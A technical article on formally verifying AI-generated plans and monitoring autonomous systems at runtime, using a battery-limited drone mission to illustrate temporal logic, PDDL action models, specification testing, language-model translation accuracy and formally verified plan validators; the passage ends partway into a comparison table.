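# Formal verification of AI-generated plans and runtime monitoring of autonomous systems

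## What can be verified about a plan, a planner and a run

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish whether a system obeys a rule. Engineers have long applied it to computer chips, operating-system kernels and cryptographic protocols, and researchers have more recently applied it to AI-generated plans. A language model receives a request, such as "photograph these three sites", and returns a list of steps for a robot, a vehicle or a software agent. A separate program then checks those steps against the rules before execution begins. Runtime monitoring takes place during execution. A monitor reads events as they happen and reports whether the system has kept a rule, has broken it, or whether it is too early to tell.

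A *plan* is a finite set of instructions that specify which actions to take, in what order and under what conditions. The *planner* is the component that produces plans, here a learned one such as a language model or a trained policy (a neural network that maps a robot's observations to its next action). The *executor* carries out the plan and may be a controller, an ordinary program or another language model. A *run*, or trace, is the sequence of states and actions that occurs in one execution.

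Plans, planners and runs need different proofs. A proof about one plan does not show that the planner's next plan will be good, or how a headwind, a worn battery or a faulty executor will affect the run.

### States, actions and a drone mission

Consider a drone that starts at its base with 100 units of battery and must photograph three sites, A, B and C. It can fly five legs, in either direction:

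| Leg | Battery cost |
|---|---|
| base–A | 15 |
| A–B | 20 |
| B–C | 25 |
| C–base | 20 |
| B–base | 15 |

Each photo uses 2 units of battery. The drone can recharge only at base, and recharging brings the battery back to 100. Every leg passes through an air corridor, which may be open or closed. The operator sets four rules: the battery never falls below 20, the drone never enters a closed corridor, it takes all three photos, and it ends at base.

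To prove anything about this mission, an engineer first needs a formal model of it. The classical choice is a *transition system* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the possible starting states, and a list of transitions, each pairing a state and an action with a possible next state. A labelling specifies which basic statements, such as "the drone is at base", are true in each state. For the drone, a state combines its position, its battery level, the photos it has taken and the status of the corridors.

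Listing every transition by hand is impractical for all but the smallest systems, so engineers usually describe actions by general rules. An action has a *precondition*, which must be true beforehand, and *effects*, the changes it makes. The precondition of "Fly from A to B" is that the drone is at A, and the effects are that the drone is at B and the battery is 20 units lower. Everything else, such as the photo of A, stays the same. A formal model has to state this too, in what logicians call a frame axiom. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi write preconditions, effects and frame axioms as logical formulas, and add a formula requiring exactly one action at each step. A collection of these action descriptions is an *action model*.

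This model allows flights that violate the battery floor or the corridor closures, so that a check can find out whether a given plan does. The model therefore does not include either rule as a precondition.

For example, the plan "fly to A, photograph A, fly back to base" produces a run of four states in the model, with battery levels of 100, 85, 83 and 68.

### Rules about order and time

A *specification* is the set of rules that a plan or run must obey, written in a formal language. Rules about order and time are usually written in *temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Computer scientists first used its best-known form, linear temporal logic, for concurrent programs and defined it over infinite runs. A drone mission ends, so the version for finite runs suits it better.

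De Giacomo and Vardi define that version position by position. Number the states of a run from 0 to the last one. Then, at any given position:

- **□φ**, "always φ", is true if φ is true there and at every later position up to the last.
- **◇φ**, "eventually φ", is true if φ is true there or at some later position, the last included.
- **φ U ψ**, "φ until ψ", is true if ψ is true at that position or some later one, and φ is true at every position before that, counting from the current one.

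A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. "Until" is the easiest operator to get wrong. "φ until ψ" requires ψ to happen eventually, so φ holding forever is not enough. The informal gloss in De Giacomo and Vardi's paper swaps φ and ψ, though their formal definition is correct. *LeanLTL* (2025), which brings several of these logics together in the Lean proof assistant, gives the usual reading in words.

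There is also a "next" operator, and on a finite run it raises a question that infinite runs do not: what is true "next" when the run is over? *LeanLTL* distinguishes a strong version, which is false at the final position, from a weak version, which is true there. De Giacomo and Vardi use the strong one to define a useful abbreviation, *Last*, which is true only at the final position. With it, the four mission rules become:

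| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| The battery never falls below 20 | □(battery ≥ 20) |
| The drone never enters a closed corridor | □¬inClosed |
| The drone takes all three photos | ◇photoA ∧ ◇photoB ∧ ◇photoC |
| The drone ends at base | ◇(Last ∧ atBase) |

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The statement *inClosed* is true in the state right after the drone flies through a closed corridor, and *photoA* is true once the drone has photographed A. The short run to A and back satisfies the first and last rules, and also the second if the corridor to A is open. It breaks the third because the drone never photographs B or C.

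Basic temporal logic is built from true-or-false statements, so strictly speaking it does not include numerical comparisons such as "battery ≥ 20". *LeanLTL* describes an extension that allows conditions from a mathematical theory, such as arithmetic, in place of those statements. Another extension is signal temporal logic, which roboticists use for quantities that vary continuously. It compares a number with a threshold and can attach a time window to each operator. Manganaris and colleagues note that it also has a numerical interpretation, called "robustness", which measures how far a run is from breaking a rule or how badly it has broken it. On the short run, the battery stays at least 48 units above the floor.

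Some formulas mean something different on finite runs than on infinite ones. On an infinite run, □◇atBase ("always, eventually at base") means that the drone keeps returning to base forever. On a finite run, as De Giacomo and Vardi show, it means only that the drone is at base in the last state, because no state follows it. Manganaris and colleagues describe an office robot that must visit two rooms infinitely often, with a formula of this form for each room. Over a finite shift, the same formulas would require the robot to finish in both rooms at once.

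### Safety and liveness

A run can break some rules partway through, but others only once it is over. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave this distinction its standard mathematical form. A *safety property* is a rule that something bad never happens. If an execution breaks the rule, it reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy it. A *liveness property* is a rule that something good eventually happens. Any partial execution can still be continued in a way that satisfies it.

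The battery and corridor rules are safety properties. A single state with 19 units left violates the battery rule, whatever the drone does later. The photo and return rules are liveness properties, since a drone that has not yet photographed C might still do so.

Safety and liveness properties also need different proofs. For safety, the prover looks for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every action preserves. For liveness, the prover typically needs a measure of remaining work that keeps shrinking and cannot shrink forever.

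Many rules combine safety and liveness. For example, "The drone does not photograph C until it has photographed A", written (¬photoC) U photoA, has a safety part (no photo of C before one of A) and a liveness part (a photo of A at some point). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

They worked with infinite executions. De Giacomo and Vardi warn that "liveness" is not quite the right word for finite executions, because mathematicians often reserve it for properties that no finite execution can settle. The distinction matters while the drone is still in the air. Once it has landed and its log is complete, every rule is either true or false.

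Even then, checking the formulas alone can fail to reveal that a violation has become unavoidable. Suppose the drone is at C with 25 units of battery left. It has not broken the battery rule, and it could still end at base. But it can no longer reach base without breaking the rule, because the flight to base would leave it with 5 units and the flight to B would leave it with none. Detecting this requires the action model as well as the rules.

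### What each proof would have to cover

Alpern and Schneider treat a property as a set of executions, and a program has the property if all its executions are in that set. Similarly, a plan satisfies a rule if every run that the model allows, when the executor follows the plan from a permitted starting state, satisfies the formula. If the plan is a fixed sequence and each action has one certain outcome, there is only one such run, and a step-by-step calculation is enough. If the plan has branches, or an action can have several outcomes, there may be many runs. *Model checking* searches them exhaustively and either confirms that they all satisfy the rule or produces one that breaks it.

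*As You Wish* (2026), a recent example of verifying individual plans, describes a mission planner for precision agriculture. Language models generate both the mission and a set of rules in temporal logic, and the model checker SPIN checks the mission against the rules. The aim is to replace human review of each mission, which makes the rules the weak point. If the language model mistranslates what the farmer wanted, the plan can pass the check and still be wrong.

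Any such result applies only to the model that was checked. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) defines formal verification as assessing whether a specification holds on "a particular formal description of the system". Suppose that, because of a headwind, the leg from base to A uses 22 units instead of 15. A proof that assumed 15 is still mathematically valid, but it no longer applies to this flight.

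Verifying the planner is much harder than verifying a single plan, because the claim has to hold for every task the planner might receive, every plan it might return, and every run of those plans. If the planner is a language model, a task can be any text a user types, and the same text can produce a different plan each time. A thousand correct plans are evidence that the planner is good, but they don't prove that the next one will be correct.

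One way around the problem is to verify a program written by the language model, which is easier than verifying the model itself. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), a language model writes a program that solves a whole family of planning problems, along with a proof that the program is correct, and Lean checks the proof. For the drone, a single program would handle any set of sites and flight costs, and the proof would cover all of them. The program then does the planning. The language model remains unverified, but the guarantee doesn't depend on it because Lean would reject a faulty proof.

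Other researchers try to verify a trained policy directly. Manganaris and colleagues devote a large part of their survey to this work and classify the methods partly by what each assumes about the policy and its environment.

Dennis and colleagues verified the decisions of an autonomous system without trying to verify their effects. They checked that the agent never believes that something bad happens, rather than that nothing bad ever happens. Their model checker tried every combination of inputs the agent could receive, so they did not have to model the outside world in detail. They applied the method to an urban search-and-rescue scenario, to satellites and to a car's adaptive cruise control.

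For the drone, a proof of this kind could establish that it never sets off on a leg that it expects to take the battery below 20. If the gauge is stuck at 80, every decision may be correct by that standard and the drone may still crash. The method also relies on agents whose program code contains explicit beliefs and goals, and a language model has no comparable code to inspect.

A program can easily check a finished run by evaluating each formula on the recorded states, provided the log is accurate. Proving in advance that a real run will satisfy the rules is harder, because the proof would have to cover the weather, the sensors, the motors, the executor and anyone else using the airspace. Dennis and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee real-world outcomes in this sense. Any such guarantee depends on assumptions about how the world behaves, and these can be so deep inside a model that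 even its builders may not notice them. Engineers therefore prove what they can about the plan and use monitors to check both the rules and the assumptions while the system operates.

In practice the work follows this order:

1. Write the action model and the rules.
2. Check the plan against them.
3. Identify what the check leaves open.
4. Decide what may run.
5. Monitor the run.
6. Switch to a simpler, separately assured behaviour if something fails.
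7. Test the whole system and make the case for certification.

### How strong the evidence is for language-model agents

The mathematics behind these methods is decades old, but evidence about how well they work on agents built from language models is recent and limited. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for such agents, drawn from a May 2026 search of six databases for work published since 2022. Fifteen of the studies were available only as preprints. By topic, 15 of the 38 are about checking a plan or workflow before execution, eight are about checking actions during execution, and six are about examining what happened afterwards. The other nine, mostly surveys and basic agent designs, fit none of these groups.

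The reviewers then rated the evidence for nine principal claims with GRADE, a system from clinical medicine. Each claim started at "High" and lost a level for each weakness they found, such as a single supporting study or a test setting far from real use. Two claims ended at "Moderate" and seven at "Very Low", the lowest level, which means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. This scheme is fairly generous, because GRADE's own guidelines start observational studies at "Low". The reviewers suggest that stricter readers lower every rating by a level.

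Two claims are rated Moderate. The first is that no agent scores above 60% on a broad safety benchmark, which covered 16 agents and 2,000 test cases. The second is that language models write grammatically valid temporal-logic formulas more than 90% of the time, though such a formula can still express the wrong rule. Neither claim is about whether verification makes agents safer. Every claim about how well a verification or monitoring method performs is rated Very Low, so a figure such as "100% conformance", which two studies support in narrow settings, is a poor guide to results in other settings. The ratings apply to measured results and don't affect whether a proof is correct.

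Dantas and colleagues report several weaknesses in the review. One person did the original screening. When three authors later screened the 37 records from a repeated search, they agreed well (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they screened only titles and abstracts. The three authors also judged that three of the 38 included studies were outside the review's scope, because those studies translate ordinary language into temporal logic but involve no agent that makes plans. All three studies are among those that support the Moderate claim about valid formulas. The repeated search also found 11 relevant papers that the review had missed, ten of which were already available at the time of the original search.

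## Writing the action model and the rules

Every check described below compares a plan or a run with an action model and a specification, so the first step is to write the model and the specification.

### An action in PDDL

Most planning researchers write action models in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL model has two files. The domain file describes the possible facts and actions, and the problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal of one task. A *classical planner*, which is a search program with no learned parts, reads both files and looks for a plan. In the domain file, the drone's flight action could look like this:

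```
(:action fly
  :parameters (?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?from) (leg ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (not (at ?from)) (at ?to)
               (decrease (battery) (cost ?from ?to))))
```

Words that start with a question mark are placeholders for places. The fact `leg` means the drone can fly directly between two places, and `cost` is how much battery the drone uses on that leg.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) defines an action's effects in the standard way, as a set of facts that the action *a* adds, add(*a*), and a set that it deletes, del(*a*). Applying the action in state *s* removes the deleted facts and then puts in the added ones, which gives the state (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). All other facts carry over, so a PDDL author doesn't need to write frame axioms. PDDL 2.1, a later version of the language, added support for quantities such as the battery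 level and for actions that take time.

The problem file for the mission puts the drone at base with 100 units and lists each leg twice, once per direction. Its goal is:

```
(:goal (and (photographed A) (photographed B) (photographed C)
            (at base)))
```

A basic PDDL goal describes only the final state, which is enough for the photos and the return to base. The battery and corridor rules apply to every state along the way, so they need temporal formulas. For the corridor rule, `fly` also needs an effect, omitted from the listing, that makes *inClosed* true whenever the action takes the drone through a closed corridor.

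### A contract for a software tool

A software agent acts by calling tools, and an engineer can describe each tool in much the same way. For example, a customer-service agent might have a tool that issues refunds:

```
refund(order, amount)
  requires  authenticated(customer)
            and owner(order) = customer
            and amount > 0
            and refunded(order) + amount <= paid(order)
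  ensures   refunded(order) = old(refunded(order)) + amount
            and no other order changes
```

The `requires` part is the precondition and the `ensures` part is the *postcondition*, which must be true when the call finishes. `old(...)` means the value before the call. If the precondition was false, the agent should not have made the call. If it was true and the postcondition is false, the tool has a bug.

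A PDDL effect is an assumption about the world, while a postcondition is a claim about a piece of code, and another program can test that claim after each call. The contract must also state explicitly that the call changes nothing else. Otherwise, a faulty tool could refund the right order, cancel a different one and still meet its contract.

### Two readings of one sentence

Rules usually start out as ordinary sentences. Suppose the operator's policy is: "A drone that comes home with less than 40 units stays at base until it has recharged." A literal translation is

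□((atBase ∧ battery < 40) → (atBase U battery = 100))

where → means "if … then". Because "until" requires its second part to happen, this formula obliges the drone to recharge. Most English speakers would not hear that obligation in the sentence. On their reading, the drone may also stay at base and never recharge:

□((atBase ∧ battery < 40) → ((atBase U battery = 100) ∨ □atBase))

where ∨ means "or". Now suppose the drone photographs A, flies home, recharges, photographs B and C, and flies home from C. It lands with 36 units and the mission ends. This run breaks the first formula and satisfies the second. Both are grammatical, and only the person who wrote the policy knows which one is right.

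Sentences from real users can be more ambiguous. In the precision-agriculture system *As You Wish*, one user asked the robot to "take 2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other". This could mean two readings from a spot between the trees, two readings of each tree, or one reading of each.

### Who writes the specification

Traditionally, an expert writes the action model and the rules. Experts are expensive, but much of their work can be reused. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, describe how this works at their company, which uses planning to test video games. An expert writes the domain file once and changes it only when the game changes substantially. Software reads the initial state directly from the game. The goal is different for every test, and a language model can translate it from a tester's description.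 For the drone, an engineer would write `fly` once, the aircraft's software would report the battery level and the open corridors, and the language model would only translate requests such as "photograph A and C".

Balyo and his co-authors tested this on 90 goals in eight domains. More than half of the goals came from employees who had never used PDDL and had not seen the domain files. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the given domain, and the correct response was to say so. Six models from 2025 gave correct answers for 92% to 96% of the goals. Each model made between two and four false positives, where it produced a PDDL goal for a request that had no correct translation. These are the errors to worry about, because the resulting goal can be valid but describe a different task. This happens, for example, if someone asks the drone to photograph A "in good light", the domain has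 no fact about light, and the translator drops the condition without saying so. False positives were frequent with an early version of the prompt, and the researchers reduced them by listing reasons why a goal might be inexpressible.

It is less clear that a language model can write the domain file. Balyo and colleagues think this still takes an expert, and the common benchmarks barely test it. As *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out, Planetarium supplies the domain file, and PlanBench, a benchmark for generating and checking plans, supplies the preconditions and effects. A third benchmark, Text2World, does test the writing of domain models, but it doesn't check whether the resulting plans work in the target environment.

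A compromise is to have a model draft the specification and a person review it. Few users can read temporal logic, so the reviewer needs something easier to judge. *As You Wish* can show the user a few example runs that its formula would accept and ask whether they match the intended mission, although in its experiments a second language model answered that question. Alternatively, the model can ask about ambiguous wording before it chooses a formula. According to Dantas and colleagues, this reduces errors in meaning, but some remain when a requirement is new or ambiguous.

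Expert specifications contain mistakes too. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write robot programs, cites an analysis of failed robot episodes. In about a quarter of them, the test for success either added a condition that the instruction never mentioned or contradicted the instruction.

### How accurate the translations are

A PDDL translation can go wrong in three ways. It may be ungrammatical, it may be grammatical but have no solution, or it may have a solution but describe the wrong task. A parser automatically detects the first failure and a classical planner detects the second, but neither detects the third.

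Zuo and colleagues built Planetarium to measure the third. It contains 145,918 pairs of descriptions and correct problem files from three textbook domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. The same task can have many correct encodings, so the benchmark turns each file into a graph of objects and facts instead of comparing text. It adds any facts that the goal implies but doesn't state, then checks whether the objects can be matched one-to-one so that the two graphs are identical.

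In 2024, 96.1% of the files GPT-4o produced parsed and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% were correct. The best fine-tuned model, Gemma 2 27B, reached 34.2%. Dantas and colleagues cite these two correctness rates as evidence that specification is the field's bottleneck. Many of the errors came from models declaring object types that the supplied domain did not use, and scores rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake.

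Those figures are now out of date. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on 60 Planetarium problems and 60 problems with numbers or durations. Each model had up to three attempts, with feedback after each failure. The table shows the final results for prompts without a worked example.

| Source | Model | Problems | Has a solution | Matches the reference |
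|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | GPT-4o | Planetarium | 94.4% | 24.8% |
| Rosa and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Planetarium sample | 100% | 93.2% |
| Rosa and colleagues | Opus 4.7 | Planetarium sample | 100% | 100% |
| Rosa and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | PDDL 2.1 | 100% | 6.7% |
| Rosa and colleagues | Opus 4.7 | PDDL 2.1 | 96.6% | 25.0% |

On Planetarium, the problems that the strongest models write are now correct almost as often as they are solvable. This result calls for caution because the sample is small, the descriptions follow templates that stay close to the PDDL, and the benchmark has been public since 2024, so the newer models may have trained on it. The choice of model also matters a lot, since GPT-4.1-mini matched the reference on only 26.7% of the same kind of problem.

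The PDDL 2.1 results look very poor, but they are hard to interpret. No equivalence test exists for these problems, so the last column counts only files that are identical to the reference apart from object names. A different but equally good encoding counts as a miss. Some misses are probably just differences in convention. In another set of domains scored the same way, a single worked example raised GPT-5.5's score from 66.7% to 98.3%. Other misses are real errors, such as an omitted starting value or the wrong quantity to minimize. The true accuracy on numerical problems, such as planning for a drone limited by its battery, is therefore unknown.

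Feedback from a classical planner is a popular way to improve translations, but it mostly corrects errors that the planner can detect. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery problem in which the model left out the road between two locations. The file parsed, the planner found no plan, and the error report led the model to add the road. In the paper's tests on 1,000 problems, 76.3% of Llama 3.1-8B's files initially parsed, and only 9.7% of those had a solution. Nearly all of the improvement in that solvable share came from fine-tuning, which raised it to 80.1%. Planner feedback then raised it to 80.7%.

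Solvability is also a risky target. If a translator omits the drone's leg from C to base, the planner will report no error, because it can route the drone through B. If the translator omits every leg to base, the planner will find no plan, but adding any invented leg to base will make the problem solvable. When Rosa and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini on three domains, the repair loop raised the share of problems that passed all the automatic checks from 40.0% to 41.7%, but lowered the share that matched the reference from 66.7% to 56.7%.

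The researchers also tried using a language model as a critic to judge whether each file was faithful to its description. They inspected 24 cases by hand and agreed with the critic in 13, about the rate expected from random guessing. The critic accepted three of the seven unfaithful files.

### Translating a whole plan

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) has language models translate the plan as well as the rule. The problems come from a simplified version of PlanBench in which the only task is to decide whether a plan is valid. The language model writes a transition system for the model checker NuSMV. Each fact becomes a true-or-false variable, each action becomes an update that happens only if its precondition is true, and a counter moves through the steps of the plan. The language model also writes the goal as a formula, ◇goal, which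 NuSMV checks.

GPT-5 achieved an F1 score of 96.3%. F1 combines precision (the share of plans it called valid that were valid) and recall (the share of valid plans it identified). The score excludes the 6.87% of cases in which NuSMV could not process the model's output. Counting those cases as failures lowers GPT-5's accuracy from 95.9% to about 89%. When the researchers asked GPT-5 directly whether each plan was valid, without a formal model, it scored 99.65%.

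Formal checking made the answers worse on this test. The argument for it is that an engineer can inspect a formal model and rely on a proof, but that only helps if the translation is right. Ramani and colleagues leave open whether it is, and report that some of the formal models GPT-5 wrote passed the check without fully capturing the intended plan.

The formula ◇goal is true if the plan reaches the goal at any point, even if a later step undoes it. A valid plan has to satisfy the goal at the end, so the drone's return rule contains *Last*.

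### Testing a specification

A wrong specification usually triggers no warning, so engineers have to look for mistakes deliberately. The most direct method is to collect some runs that the rules should accept and some they should reject, then check whether the formulas classify each run correctly.

Suppose the operator writes "the drone must come home with at least 20 units", and a translator produces ◇(Last ∧ atBase ∧ battery ≥ 20). This sounds right, but it checks the battery only once, on the final arrival at base. Consider the following run:

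| Step | Battery afterwards |
|---|---|
| Fly to B | 85 |
| Photograph B | 83 |
| Fly to C | 58 |
| Photograph C | 56 |
| Fly to B | 31 |
| Fly to base | 16 |
| Recharge | 100 |
| Fly to A | 85 |
| Photograph A | 83 |
| Fly to base | 68 |

The drone finishes with 68 units, so the formula accepts the run. But on the first trip home, the drone left B with 31 units and fell below 20 in the air, 11 units into a 15-unit leg. The correct rule, □(battery ≥ 20), fails as soon as the drone lands with 16. An intermediate version, □(atBase → battery ≥ 20), checks the battery at every landing and would also fail at 16, but only after the drone had flown below the limit. If the battery had died on the way, the drone would never have reached base, and this version would not have detected the violation.

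*As You Wish* shows the user example runs for approval, all of which its formula accepts. An unwanted run among them reveals that the formula is too loose. If the formula is too strict, the runs it wrongly rejects never appear, so the user also has to supply runs that ought to pass to catch this error.

**Rules that can never fail.** The `fly` action in the listing above never makes *inClosed* true, so □¬inClosed holds for every plan, including one that goes straight through a closed corridor. The check passes, and the report looks the same as it would for a plan that avoids closed corridors. Logicians call such a rule *vacuously* true. The same can happen to any "if … then" rule whose condition never arises. For instance, the policy about landing with less than 40 units holds trivially in a mission where the drone always lands with at least 40. This is harmless if the condition could arise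 in some other mission. An engineer can use a model checker to search for any run in which the condition is true. If no such run exists, either the rule or the action model is wrong.

**Deliberately altered rules.** Engineers can also test the examples by changing a rule slightly and checking whether any verdict changes. For example, the correct rule rejects the run in the table and accepts the earlier run that photographs A first and finishes with 36 units. Together, these two runs expose the formula that checks only the end. But changing the limit in the correct rule from 20 to 30 changes neither verdict. Any whole number from 17 to 36 gives the same verdicts, so the two runs barely test the limit. Adding a run whose lowest level is exactly 20 and another whose lowest level is 19 would catch any change to a different whole number, and would also distinguish "at least 20" from "more than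 20".

Two people who separately translate a rule into a formula may make different mistakes, and if their formulas disagree, at least one is wrong. A model checker can find a run that one formula accepts and the other rejects. For the policy about staying at base, one such run ends at base with 36 units. The operator can decide whether the policy should allow that run without having to interpret the formulas.

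*As You Wish* uses a version of this method. Separate instances of a language model write the mission and the formula, and at first they compare only the number of tasks they found. A third model, the arbiter, then judges the example runs. If it rejects them, the system treats the formula as wrong and requests a new one. If it approves them and the model checker finds a violation, the system treats the mission as wrong. Both attributions are assumptions, and the arbiter could also be wrong. The researchers concede that they have no principled way to decide which translation is at fault, and that the choice becomes harder for complex missions, which have more plausible interpretations.

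The system succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts on missions with explicit wording, such as "less than 30°C", and in 19 of 25 on missions with vaguer wording, such as "low". It also succeeded in all 20 attempts on four missions from farmers. Claude Sonnet 4 produced both translations, and only the arbiter, GPT-5, came from another company. Two copies of one model may well misread a sentence in the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence that the translations are correct.

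The last method, clause-by-clause coverage, needs no special tools. An engineer splits the request into clauses and links each one to the formula that expresses it. Unlinked clauses are omissions, like "in good light" above, and unlinked formulas are additions, like the unmentioned success conditions in the robot episodes that Li and colleagues cite.

This method still can't find a rule that nobody wrote down. One farmer asked the *As You Wish* robot to plant a 300-foot row in a field of about 285 by 275 feet. The system had the field's dimensions, but no formula required the robot to stay inside the field. The results count what is apparently the same mission as a success in all five attempts. The researchers conclude that some constraints should apply to every mission, whether or not the user mentions them. Their system uses a fragment of temporal logic with no "always" operator, so they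 would have to write "never leave the field" as "stay in the field until the mission is over".

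## Checking a fixed sequence of actions

Once an engineer has written the action model and the rules, a program can check a proposed plan against them. For a fixed list of actions with certain outcomes, a *plan validator* calculates the single possible run one step at a time:

1. Start with the initial state and test the rules on it.
2. Take the next action in the plan. If its precondition is false in the current state, reject the plan.
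3. Apply the action's effects to get the next state.
4. Test the rules on the new state. If it breaks one, reject the plan.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no actions are left.
6. Test the goal on the final state, and accept the plan if the goal is true.

Step 4 suits "always" rules, which need one test per state. At the end, the validator can evaluate other formulas, such as those with "until", on the complete list of states.

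### The drone's plan and a repair

Suppose all corridors are open and a language model proposes that the drone fly the loop base–A–B–C–base, taking a photo at each site.

| Action | Precondition | Battery afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fly to A | at base | 85 |
| Photograph A | at A | 83 |
| Fly to B | at A | 63 |
| Photograph B | at B | 61 |
| Fly to C | at B | 36 |
| Photograph C | at C | 34 |
| Fly to base | at C | 14 |

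The plan breaks the battery rule, because the last leg leaves 14 units and the minimum is 20. A validator that tested only the preconditions and the goal would accept the plan, since every precondition is true and the drone ends at base with all three photos.

The validator reports an error on the last leg, but the mistake comes earlier. The drone reaches C with 36 units, so even if it skipped the photo and flew straight home, it would land with 16. The decision to change is the one at B, where the drone has 61 units and can still get home safely. The repaired plan returns to base from there and recharges before visiting C:

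| Action | Battery afterwards |
|---|---|
| Fly to A | 85 |
| Photograph A | 83 |
| Fly to B | 63 |
| Photograph B | 61 |
| Fly to base | 46 |
| Recharge | 100 |
| Fly to C | 80 |
| Photograph C | 78 |
| Fly to base | 58 |

The lowest reading is 46, so the validator accepts the plan.

If a validator can't test rules on intermediate states, an engineer can write the rules into a copy of the action model. For the battery rule, `fly` would get an extra precondition requiring the battery level minus the charge used on the leg to be at least 20. *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark for planning under temporal constraints, uses a tool to write the constraints into the planning problem automatically. Its checker then simulates the plan as usual.

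### Why checking is easier than planning

A validator calculates one new state per action, so its work grows with the length of the plan. A planner may have to search through far more states. With 30 sites, there are over a billion (2³⁰) combinations of photos the drone could have taken so far, but a plan to photograph every site might have only about 70 steps.

In general, deciding whether a classical planning problem has a plan is *PSPACE-complete*. A computer can do it using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and the task is at least as hard as every other problem with that property. No known algorithm is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

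Although checking a plan takes little computation relative to its length, the plan can be very long. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs has a short description, but its shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

### Who checks the checker?

Validators can have bugs too. The most widely used one, VAL, has checked plans for most of the international planning competitions. Its C++ code includes many optimizations for speed, which make it hard to see whether the code matches the definition of a valid plan. Abdulaziz and Lammich's *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (2018) reported bugs in both VAL and INVAL, a slower validator whose code follows the definition more closely.

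The most serious bug made VAL accept invalid plans because it could confuse two facts whose object names formed the same string when joined, such as P(OA, OB) and P(O, AOB). In a drone mission with sites called A, AA, B and AB, a validator with this bug might allow a flight from AA to B because the model has a leg from A to AB. VAL also rejected some valid plans that contained an action with no precondition, and it crashed on 111 competition problems. INVAL could run forever if the types in a domain referred to each other in a circle. Testing on the competition problems would not have revealed VAL's wrong verdicts, because none occurred there.

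Abdulaziz and Lammich then built a validator in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small core program checks every proof. They began with a mathematical definition of a valid plan, which takes about 50 lines, compared with 224 for the corresponding code in VAL. The central part is recursive:

- An empty plan leads from state M to state M′ if M and M′ are the same.
- A plan that starts with action *a* leads from M to M′ if the precondition of *a* is true in M and the rest of the plan leads from the state after *a* to M′.

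A plan is valid if it leads from the initial state to a state in which the goal is true. Abdulaziz and Lammich proved that their program accepts a plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan meets this definition. They also proved some facts about the definition as sanity checks, since a mistake in it would carry over into the program. The program ran about as fast as VAL on most of the competition domains. It doesn't support numeric conditions, so an engineer using it for the drone would have to turn each battery level into a separate fact, such as "the battery is at 85".

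*Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) extended this work to plans whose actions take time and may overlap. Such an action can require a condition to stay true from start to end. Suppose a photo takes ten seconds and the drone must stay at the site throughout. A plan that starts the flight to B five seconds into the photo of A is invalid, even though the drone was at A when the photo began. The validator sorts all the start and end times. At each one, it tests the conditions of the actions under way and the preconditions of whatever is starting or ending, then applies the effects. It also rejects simultaneous changes that interfere, for instance when one adds a fact that the other deletes.

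VAL has the user set a minimum time gap between interfering actions, and it rejects valid plans if the gap is too large. Abdulaziz and Koller's validator calculates with exact fractions and needs no such setting. In their tests on domains from the 2014 competition, it always gave the same result as VAL. It was slower but never took more than a second.

### Proving that no plan exists

When a validator rejects a plan, another plan may still work. Sometimes an operator needs to know whether any plan could, for example whether the drone can complete its mission without recharging. It cannot. The loop uses 80 units, the least of any route that visits all three sites and returns to base. The photos use another 6, leaving 14, and every other route uses at least 90. Proving that no plan works requires ruling out every possible route, which no single run can do.

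*Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2026) describes the difference between checking a plan and checking that no plan exists in terms of certificates, pieces of evidence that a fairly simple program can check. A plan is its own certificate, because the program only has to execute its steps. For most planning languages, a certificate that no plan exists is exponentially long in the worst case, unless two classes of problems, NP and PSPACE, are the same, which few computer scientists expect.

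Their system certifies that problems with durations and whole-number quantities have no plan. A verified program first translates the problem into a network of *timed automata*, which are state machines with clocks. An unverified model checker then searches for a run of the network that reaches the goal. If it finds none, it writes a certificate that none exists, which a second verified program checks. The main theorem states that if the problem has a valid plan, the network has a run that reaches the goal, so if there is no such run, there is no plan. A bug in the model checker might prevent an answer but can't produce a false one, because the certificate checker would reject the faulty certificate.

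The theorem holds in only one direction. The translation tests numeric conditions at the start and end of an action but not in between, so the network may have runs that don't correspond to any valid plan. The system can therefore fail to detect that a problem has no plan.

The verified system is also slow. It proved that 75 of 397 benchmark problems have no plan, and it ran out of time or memory on 311. The best unverified tool in the comparison proved this for 146. On one set of 128 problems about robots with limited batteries, the verified system proved it for none.

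AI models wrote more than 99% of the code and proofs for the system's numeric part. Isabelle checks these proofs as strictly as human-written ones, so they are no less reliable. People still have to read the definitions and the theorem to make sure they express the intended claim.

The three proofs cover different things:

| Work | What the proof establishes | What the user still has to trust |
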